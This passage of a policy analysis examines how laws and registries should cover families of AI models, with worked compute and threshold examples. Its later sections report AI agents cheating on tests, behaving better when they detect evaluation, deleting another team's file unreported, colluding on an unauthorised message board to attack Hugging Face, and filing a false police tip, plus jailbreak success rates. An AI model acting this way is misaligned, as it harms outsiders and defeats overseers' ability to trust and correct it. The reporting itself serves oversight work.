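In the example family, that rule would probably work well for Code, whose developer trained it for security work. It might miss Small, which has low scores and no special purpose but is the only member that outsiders can download and retrain. The safety benchmarks are also uneven. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity fairly mature and those for harmful manipulation at an early stage. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover very narrow problems, and many include AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren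 therefore wants human experts to keep attacking models in ways that a fixed test would not anticipate. A dual trigger is better than a single score, but officials would still have to decide which members of a family to report on.

### Models that lead on nothing

The registry proposal selects the top scorer on each dimension. This can leave out a model that is very good at several things but best at none. Consider three invented models, A, B and C, and an attack with two steps, one requiring cyber skills and the other biology. For simplicity, assume that each score is the chance of completing that step and that the steps are independent.

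| Model | Cyber score | Biology score | Chance of completing both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 9% |
| B | 10 | 90 | 9% |
| C | 80 | 80 | 64% |

Model A represents the family on cyber and model B on biology. Model C has the top score on neither, so nobody reports on it, although it is seven times as likely as A or B to complete the attack. McKernon and colleagues' fixed threshold of 80% would happen to cover C, but it would not cover a model that scored 79% on both tests, which would still have a 62% chance of completing the attack.

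C matters most when an attacker can't get hold of both specialists, A and B, or can't divide the work between them because each step requires skills from both fields. Otherwise, the attacker could use A for the cyber step and B for the biology, and succeed 81% of the time.

A regulator could require a report on every model that no other model in the family dominates. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. None of A, B and C dominates another, so the regulator would get reports on all three. In the example family, Large scores 60% on cyberattacks and 55% on biology, so it dominates Medium (45% and 42%) and Small (20% and 18%). Neither Large nor Code (75% and 41%) dominates the other, so the developer would report on both.

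This rule lets officials be sure of including the most dangerous member, as far as the chosen tests measure danger, without having to agree on how the skills combine. If a formula for overall danger never goes down when one of the scores goes up, a model that dominates another must rate at least as high on that formula. At least one undominated model will therefore have the highest value under any such formula.

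This rule would require more reports. In a family of ten models whose scores on different tests were independent, an average of about three would be undominated on two tests, five on three tests and seven on four. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes a single index tempting but also lowers these numbers enough to make this rule practical. Officials would need to allow for measurement error so that one lucky answer didn't trigger a separate report. They would also do best with a short list of tests for serious harms, since each added test gives more models a chance to be undominated.

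The alternative is to also report on the model with the highest combined score. With a simple average, C scores 80 and A and B each score 50, so C would be reported on. C would also rank first under any weighting that gave neither skill more than seven-eighths of the total. But averages can miss balanced models. If C had scored 45 on both tests, A or B would have beaten it under every weighting, even though C's chance of completing both steps, about 20%, would still have been more than twice theirs. Multiplying the scores would rank C first in that case, but would be the wrong formula for an attack that needs only one of the skills.

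A combined score therefore works best when officials have a particular kind of attack in mind. They usually won't know in advance how an attacker would combine a model's skills, so reporting on every undominated model is the safer default. A combined score can then help them decide which reports to read first.

Even then, the result depends on which dimensions are on the list. Small is dominated only because every dimension compared is a test score. If officials added how easily a user can remove a model's safeguards, Small would rank first on that dimension, and the developer would have to report on Small too.

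## Whether other members inherit the same obligations

If the developer of the four invented models reports on Large and Code, it still needs to know its obligations for Medium and Small. It could have none, have to provide only a short entry, or have to meet every obligation that applies to Large and Code.

A model can inherit coverage, reporting detail and safeguards from a related model. It inherits coverage if the law applies to it only because the law applies to its relative. It inherits reporting detail if the developer has to describe it as fully as the relative, and safeguards if the developer has to protect it in the same way, for example with the same security around its weights. Lawmakers can choose these separately. They might cover every model distilled from a powerful one but require the developer to report only each one's name. That would cost the developer almost nothing,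 while securing every distilled model as tightly as the original could cost millions.

Whether a model inherits duties also depends on how the models are related. If duties pass through family membership, a duty on any member can extend to any other. Suppose a law requires stronger security for any model that scores at least 70% on the cyberattack test, and Large, Medium and Code count as one family. Code scores 75%, so Large and Medium need the stronger security too, although Large scores 60% and Medium 45%. If duties pass through descent, they pass only from a teacher or base model to the models built from it, so Code's score doesn't affect Medium's duties.

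There is good reason to extend a security duty from Code to Medium, because a thief who stole Medium's weights could repeat the training that produced Code with a sixth of the compute used to train Medium. This argument is much weaker for a model that shares only a brand name with Code.

### The registry authors' case for inheritance

McKernon and colleagues want members of a model family to share obligations, mainly to stop developers from abusing the family category. Under their proposal, a developer describes only a family's most capable members in full, so it can save work by filing all its new models as one family. Registry staff would prefer families of similar models. The proposal therefore requires every member to meet similar reporting criteria, and similar binding requirements in future laws. If one version crosses a threshold for stronger cybersecurity, for instance, the requirement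 would apply to every version in its family. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to respond by grouping their models by capability and intended use.

Under the proposal, other family members clearly inherit safeguards. They don't seem to inherit coverage, since developers add only models that already qualify for the registry. The proposal is confusing about how much detail developers must report. All members are supposed to meet the reporting standards of the most capable ones, but developers need to report only the name of a version that doesn't beat the family's best by the set margin. These two rules are compatible only if the inherited standard requires less than a complete submission, such as checking the entry twice a year.

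Whether the remedy works depends on what there is to inherit. A developer gains by adding a model to a family if

cost of the full report it avoids > extra cost of the requirements the model inherits

Suppose a full report on Medium would cost $100,000, and a future law makes the developer spend $2 million a year on securing Large. If Medium joined Large's family, the developer would save the cost of the report but spend up to $2 million more a year on securing Medium. It would therefore keep the models in separate families, as McKernon and colleagues intend. But they also recommend that the registry itself include no mandatory standards. Until some other law adds costly requirements, Medium would inherit almost nothing, and the developer would save money by merging the families.

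Once burdensome requirements arrive, the incentive reverses and favors splitting models into separate families, even where grouping them would be sensible. Developers could minimize their burden by giving every model its own family, so that none inherits any obligations. McKernon and colleagues don't say whether a developer could move an existing model to a new family at that point. If it could, developers might merge their models while inheritance added no burden and split them once it did.

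Splitting a family gives officials more full reports, but it also means judging each model by its own measurements, which may understate how dangerous it is. If the developer had never run the cyberattack test on Code, a family rule could still give Code the security that Large needed. Code would not get that security as a family of one, and a developer worried about what testing might reveal would have a reason to separate it from the rest.

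Officials could prevent much of this by defining model families themselves. If a family consisted of all models descended from a single pre-training run, the developer could remove Code from Medium's family only by training it again from scratch, which would use about seven times as much compute as the extra training did. The developer also couldn't combine unrelated models into one family to reduce paperwork.

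But this solution also removes most of the registry paper's argument for inheritance, which was that inheritance would constrain the developer's choice of family. If developers have no such choice, inheritance needs a different justification, namely that a model's relatives are likely to be dangerous in similar ways.

### California's rule: each model's own training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies its threshold of 10^26 FLOP to each model's own training compute, including later training stages, and does not use the concept of a model family. It therefore covers only Large.

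Under this way of counting, a model inherits the training compute of its base model. If the developer had built Code from Large, Code's count would start at Large's 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and SB 53 would cover it however little training came afterwards. But in distillation, the student model's count starts from zero, even if a model far above the threshold generated much of its training text.

A covered model needs a new report only if it is a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers decide what counts as substantial and must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A version of Code built from Large would have needed only about 3% more compute than Large, so a developer that judged modifications by compute could easily decide that it needed no report, while one that judged them by test scores would probably decide that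 it did.

The developer has very few duties if it doesn't release its strongest model. Suppose it uses Large only inside the company and releases the other three models. It is still a frontier developer because it trained Large. If it also meets the law's revenue test, it must publish a safety framework and send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of the risks from using Large internally. But it doesn't have to publish a report on any of the released models, since none exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

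SB 53 also requires a developer to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models within 15 days, but only encourages reports about its other foundation models. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents when they report a catastrophic danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the threshold. An employee in that role who reported such a danger from Code would therefore be protected, but the developer wouldn't have to report an attack that used it.

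The Legislature found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, which may call for more legislation. The California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the department's first recommendations on updating the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favour counting each model's own compute, which is easier to predict and check than the compute used for related models.

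### New York's lost clause on distilled models

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) originally went further. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million worth of compute to train, as well as any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. A distilled model could therefore inherit coverage while falling far below the main threshold.

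The clause had several limits. It applied only to supervised learning, in which the student learns from examples, so a developer that used a large model to grade a smaller one's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that the clause didn't cover this. The Act also gave no test for whether a student's capabilities were similar enough to the teacher's. Finally, obligations passed down only one generation, because the teacher itself had to be above the main threshold, so a student's own students did not inherit them.

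In the example family, the Act's two main conditions, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, coincide if a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP. At that price, Medium cost $60 million to train and Small cost $4.8 million. Small falls just short of the $5 million minimum, and with a cyberattack score of 20% it could hardly count as similar to Large anyway. Medium meets the minimum, but lawyers could argue over whether its score of 45% is similar to Large's 60%. Whether Code qualifies is even less clear, because the developer made it by fine-tuning a model that was only partly distilled.

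The distillation clause never took effect. A bill introduced in January (New York State Assembly, 2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Cooley confirms that the amended law has neither the distillation clause nor the minimum training cost, so New York will cover only Large.

The new text also copies California's rule on substantially modified versions, but leaves out the sentence encouraging reports about incidents with smaller models. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. Its annual reports, which start in 2028, can recommend changes to the law, so the office could propose restoring the distillation clause.

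Illinois also has a frontier law, Senate Bill 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the three share core priorities. How Illinois treats a distilled or modified model still depends on the definitions in its own statute, which a developer would need to check separately.

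### From SB 1047 to the ASSURE Act

California's vetoed bill of 2024, SB 1047, had a special category for versions of a covered model, called "covered model derivatives". Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list its contents:

- unmodified copies of a covered model;
- copies changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning;
- copies combined with other software;
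- copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Under SB 1047, heavy enough fine-tuning would have made a copy of a model a covered model in its own right. The bill's text, in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have let a state agency change the compute threshold later.

All of these derivatives start as copies, so a student model with its own weights would not have been one. On a literal reading, someone who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests would have made neither a covered model nor a derivative, because the fine-tuning would have cost far less than $10 million.

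The latest Californian proposal, AB 1, would instead lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53 (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). If California kept its current way of counting, the lower threshold would cover Medium and Code, but not Small, without any rule about families.

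AB 1 would also require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. This would help address teacher models that are never released. The largest developers would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state, and all frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours.

The bill is at the start of the legislative process, and federal law could override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced that draft yet.

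### Counting the text a teacher writes

The EU's approach lies between ignoring the teacher model and treating the student the same as the teacher. Under the preamble to the AI Act, a model's training compute includes the compute used for all activities meant to improve its capabilities before release, such as generating synthetic data (text or other material produced by AI). So if Large writes training text for Small, the compute used to write it counts towards Small's total.

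Writing takes less compute per token than training, because nothing has to adjust the parameters afterwards, so the formula has a 2 in place of the 6:

compute for writing = 2 × teacher's parameters × tokens written

Large has 2 trillion parameters and generated 4 trillion tokens for each student, which took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the compute used to train Small. Including it brings Small's total to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the European Commission would not need to designate it. Medium's total rises from 6 to 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total for Code, which uses Medium's weights, rises from 7 to 8.6 × 10^25.

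Small would have crossed the threshold if Large had generated only about 1.3 trillion tokens for it. But the result depends heavily on the size of the teacher. If Medium had generated the same 4 trillion tokens, that would have taken only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Small would have stayed below the threshold at 6.8 × 10^24. A developer could take advantage of this by using a large model to teach a medium-sized one, which then generates the text for the smallest.

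This method needs less information than a full account of how the teacher was made. A developer that ran the teacher itself will know the teacher's parameter count and how many tokens it generated, but one that bought text generated by a competitor's model may know only the number of tokens.

The preamble doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher. Before the Commission published its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos also found it unclear whether the Act's threshold accounted for reusing a model that was itself below the threshold. Counting the teacher's training would make a big difference in the example family, because training Large took 22 times as much compute as it used to generate text for each student.

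### Counting the teacher's own training

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Curl (2025) suggests that California may have to add a teacher model's compute to its student's to close a gap in SB 53. A student can rival its teacher with far less compute, so a developer could train a very large model, distil it into a small one with frontier capabilities, and release the small one outside the law's scope.

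If the same company trained both the teacher and the student, the law still covers that company, because the teacher makes it a frontier developer. But the public gets no report on the student, which may be the only one of the two models it can use. The gap is wider if the teacher belongs to another company, since the student's developer might never have trained a model above the threshold.

That is also the situation in which regulators would find it hardest to trace the compute. Curl points out that Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, its open-weight model. A company that fine-tunes Qwen may not know whether the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and the state may not know either. Similarly, they may not know how much compute was used to train a student model's teacher. A student may also have learned from several teachers, or from AI-written text that its developer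 collected from the web without knowing which model produced it.

Curl also worries about covering too many companies. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively, and if it fine-tuned the model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb would have a defence that Curl doesn't discuss, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute to train the model. Airbnb would have used only the small amount needed for fine-tuning. On that reading, the modified model could inherit frontier status without Airbnb having any duties.

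This protects Airbnb, but it would also protect a company whose whole business was building powerful products on other companies' open models. Curl proposes counting all the compute behind a model but limiting the duties to companies with a substantial AI development business. The article leaves the change to California's Department of Technology, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact.

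A rule on teacher models would also need to specify how much of a model's training data must come from a teacher for the teacher's compute to count. Large generated a tenth of the tokens used to train Small. If all of Large's training compute counts towards Small, Small's total is 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Large's own. If only a tenth counts, to match Large's share of the tokens, Small's total is 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The first method would give almost the same total if Large had generated only a single page. Without a minimum share, almost any model trained on recent web text might inherit the compute of every major chatbot.

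Full counting also makes compute useless for ranking models within a family, because it gives every student a higher total than its teacher. Small would rank above Large on compute despite scoring 40 points lower on the cyberattack test. The totals would keep growing with each generation of students, whether or not the models improved. New York's original clause avoided this by extending a teacher's coverage to its student without adding the teacher's compute to the student's total, and by stopping after one generation.

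Pistillo and Villalobos propose a simpler adjustment, in which regulators applying a threshold allow for the compute a developer saves by reusing an existing model. They estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to about ten. With the full tenfold adjustment, a student trained with 10^25 FLOP would count as a model trained with 10^26. Regulators would need to know only that the developer had reused a model, not how much compute had gone into the teacher.

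But ten is an upper estimate, and a student that takes a tenth of its text from a teacher probably saves much less than one that takes all of it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their figures were not designed to measure such savings. A law that used the maximum for every student would overestimate the savings for many of them. It might be more reasonable to use the adjusted figure only to decide which students to test.

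Pistillo and Villalobos also recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, when it reaches 14.4% of that compute. Code's extra training was 17% of Medium's, so it would narrowly count. But a 2% average gain is a poor guide to how much a narrow skill has improved. They show three groups of models in which fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute had a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks. California's approach of counting all later training is easier to apply and harder to dispute.

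One suggestion is to allow for a saving of 20% to 76% when a developer enlarges a trained model and then continues training it. That range is wide, which is another reason to treat adjusted totals as rough estimates.

### The example family under each rule

The totals below show how much the counting method matters. The last column multiplies each student's own training by ten, and treats Code as a student because the developer built it from a student.

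| Model | Own training (FLOP) | With Large's writing | With Large's writing and training | Tenfold adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Medium | 6 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Small | 4.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Code | 7 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^26 |

Combining these totals with each threshold gives the following coverage:

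| Rule | Large | Medium | Small | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act: own training above 10^26 | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed: the same, with a cost test, plus costly distilled models | Yes | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| SB 1047, vetoed: own training above 10^26, with a cost test, plus copies | Yes | No | No | No |
| AB 1, if it keeps SB 53's method of counting: own training above 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
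| EU AI Act: training and synthetic data above 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenfold adjustment for students, with a threshold of 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Teacher's training included, with a threshold of 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The registry proposal doesn't fit in this table because its rule concerns what happens after a model qualifies. If Large, Medium and Code all qualified and the developer filed them together, any future security requirement that one of them triggered would apply to all three. Small would have to be in a separate family because its weights are open.

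For Medium and Code, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives the same coverage as the more complicated rules about teachers, and officials don't have to trace anything. That is a strong argument for lowering the threshold before adding a distillation clause. Small is a harder case because only the two rules that count Large's writing or training in full cover it. Those rules depend on how the developer made Small, but the main worry is its open weights. A rule about open weights would address that risk directly.

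Inheriting Large's safeguards would do little for Small, because the developer can't protect or monitor copies that people have already downloaded. The developer would therefore have to find out whether Small needs those safeguards before releasing it.

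## Whether the top model's results hold for the others

The case for assessing one model on behalf of a family depends on risk rising with capability. If it does, the most capable model poses the most risk, and a developer that finds that risk acceptable can accept the other models too. But risk also depends on a model's propensity for harmful behavior, its safeguards and its reach, meaning how many people use it and on what terms, including whether they can download its weights.

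For deliberate misuse, a rough formula combines these parts:

expected harm = attempts × chance the safeguards fail × chance the model succeeds × harm per success

Accidents need a different formula, because nobody is trying to get past the safeguards:

expected harm = tasks × chance the model misbehaves × harm per incident

Capability affects how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm a success or an incident can do. Propensity is how likely the model is to misbehave, and reach determines the number of attempts and tasks.

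Suppose Large's safeguards fail in 2% of attempted cyberattacks, while attackers who download Small remove its safeguards altogether. Large scores 60% on the cyberattack test and Small scores 20%. An attempt with Large then succeeds 1.2% of the time (0.02 × 0.60), and an attempt with Small succeeds 20% of the time, almost 17 times as often. But Small probably succeeds only at the easier tasks, and it has no chance in an attack that only Large can carry out, however many people try. So Large may be the worst case for a rare catastrophe, while Small is the worst case for frequent, lesser attacks.

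### Capability

The best recent evidence for the premise is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

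Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Its median cost was $168, compared with $429 for its predecessor.

Tests on real software and hardware in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra at 63%. On the hard challenges, Sol succeeded at 17% and Astra at 39%, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity. Before releasing Astra, it said it could not rule out "Critical", the level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems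 without human help.

All these results compare a newer generation with an older one. They are good evidence that stronger models pose a greater hacking risk, but weaker evidence of how a large model compares with the smaller ones released alongside it. Anthropic made a closer comparison in May 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 together. It released Opus under its AI Safety Level 3 protections and Sonnet under the less strict Level 2. That fits the premise, but Anthropic needed the smaller model's own results to justify the lighter protection, as it did with Claude Haiku 4.5.

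The Zero Energy result concerns only capability. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to find out what a model can do but doesn't show how often a member of the public could get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

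Even a capability result can go out of date while the model's name stays the same. In an earlier test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint (a version saved at a different point in the model's development) completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the later checkpoint also broke into a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had broken into, which is harder to attribute to luck.

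Cheating can distort the ranking too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts. The researchers audited all 1,518 runs. Without an instruction not to cheat, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes, they used tricks such as finding published solutions online or reading the answer from the test's own files. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. A developer that picked its representative model by raw score could therefore pick one that cheats more over one that is better at hacking.

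### Propensity

Cheating is a risk in itself once companies give AI agents real work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds a shortcut to a good score, or makes a job look finished, without doing what the user wanted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes tests in which each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The table shows nine of the 20 models.

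| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest flagships have some of the lowest cheating rates, which suggests that this kind of risk does not rise with capability. The developer seems to matter a great deal, since all seven of the models that cheated least came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

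Google's models show the widest range. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, but they belong to different generations, so these figures can't separate the effect of size from that of newer training. The cause hardly matters for a regulator that groups models by brand name, because a report on Neon would have misled readers about 3.8 Flash regardless. Google DeepMind's reuse of Gemini 3.7 Flash's results would not have revealed the difference either, because models with the same dangerous capabilities can cheat at different rates.

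Comparisons within one generation are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol differ by 0.3 percentage points, which is almost certainly too little to be meaningful, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Astra's result would have been a good enough estimate of Sol's. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen were released within a week of each other, but Hydrogen's rate was more than double Neon's. Google could not have known whether the two models' rates would be similar without testing both.

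In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published an analysis of cheating in its own hacking tests. An automated monitor read the record of each run and flagged any in which the model went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. It may have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the figures for about 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. By the two-standard-error rule, a gap between two of these models must exceed about 4 points to be meaningful, so the figures show no trend from one version to the next. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, 7.8%, although it was the first to complete the institute's 32-step attack. The institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, and not just on its capability.

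Low rates of misbehaviour in the most capable models may also mislead if those models can tell they are being tested, as Anthropic's audit suggested of Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When a line was added to the prompt explaining that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, regulators should be more cautious about generalising from the top model's propensity results than from those of the other models, whether to the rest of the family or to the top model's own behaviour in ordinary use.

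Whether Fable 5.2's results hold for Opus 5.5 also depends on the test. Gray Swan found the same rate for both models, but on the benchmark that peralice and colleagues are developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

Sometimes the larger model does behave worse. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm raised their rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating would do serious harm from 28% to 78%. The effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were synthetic and built to a similar pattern, which may have made it easier for the cheating to generalise. Among models that the researchers had not fine-tuned, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and the small o4-mini all cheated successfully on more than half of the tasks that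 required serious harm and evading oversight, so size would not have identified these three.

### Safeguards

Developers often put their best safeguards on their strongest model, which makes a weaker one easier to misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so its refusals failed nearly five times as often.

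Multiplying these rates by Irregular's gives a rough estimate of the effect. On hard challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol would comply 41% of the time and succeed in 17% of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 7%. GPT-6 Astra would comply 8.5% of the time and succeed in 39% of those cases, for about 3%. By this measure, the weaker model is more useful to an attacker on hard challenges, and the two are about equally useful on easy ones.

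That calculation is weak evidence, because the two companies used different tasks and an attacker who fails can try again. Refusals are also only one layer of protection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two whose safeguards held, despite its poor refusal rate in OpenAI's tests, and its other layers of protection may explain the difference. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were broken for less than $300 each, so a company's high-end model isn't necessarily well protected.

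In Gray Swan's tracker, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons worked 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% on its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 3.3%. These small gaps grow when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give about a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra's chemical weapons safeguards and a 69% chance against Sol's.

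Models with the same weights can have different safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one checkpoint, some with classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers) and some without. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout. A refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" therefore means little unless the report also describes the set-up tested.

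For smaller models, it helps to distinguish classifiers from refusals trained into the weights. If a developer runs the same classifiers in front of every model in a family, it can reuse much of its evidence about those classifiers. But a distilled student will learn its teacher's refusals only if the teacher's text contains enough of them. Large could write 4 trillion tokens of code and textbook prose for Small without refusing anything. Small would then need its own safety training, and Large's refusal rate would reflect a different training process.

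A quantised version is compressed from the full model's parameters, so it should behave much like the full model on most questions. But refusals matter most in a small number of unusual conversations, and if the quantised version got those wrong, its average score on general benchmarks would hardly change.

Testing refusals separately takes fairly little work. If a model refuses all of 300 independent dangerous prompts, its true failure rate on such prompts is probably below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 4% rate takes about 580 prompts for each model by the two-standard-error rule. A developer that already has the prompts and an automated grader can run that many on every version it sells.

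### Whether a weaker model's misbehaviour matters

A defender of the premise could accept all this and reply that a weak model's bad behaviour does less damage. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, supports that reply. OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a hacking benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which grew out of efforts to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. Less capable agents might also have tried to fool the scorer but failed to coordinate or to break into a real company.

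According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the AI Security Institute likewise warns that a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models improve, because they could find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's test. If people used both models equally, Astra's incidents would have to do about 78 times as much harm on average for its total risk to be as high. That is easy to imagine when the harm is a break-in at a well-defended company, but much less plausible when it is deleting a colleague's files, which takes little skill.

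In July 2026, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. This took about as much ability as filling in a form, so a reassuring result on dangerous capabilities wouldn't have ruled it out. The incident also shows that a small model's mistake can affect an outsider. One incident can't show whether Haiku is more likely to do this than a larger Claude model.

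Scale of use weakens the reply further. Developers make small models cheap so that customers will use them for high-volume work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public posts reporting misbehaving agents, sorted by severity with an automated classifier. About 79% described negligible or minor harm, and 121 (3.4%) described severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well. But suppose Small handles 20 times as many tasks as Large and misbehaves at the same rate per task. Even if its incidents were only a tenth as likely to be severe, it would cause twice as many severe incidents as Large.

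The reply is also weaker for open-weight models, because their developers can't fix downloaded copies the way OpenAI fixed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found a weakness. Four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, according to Faisal.

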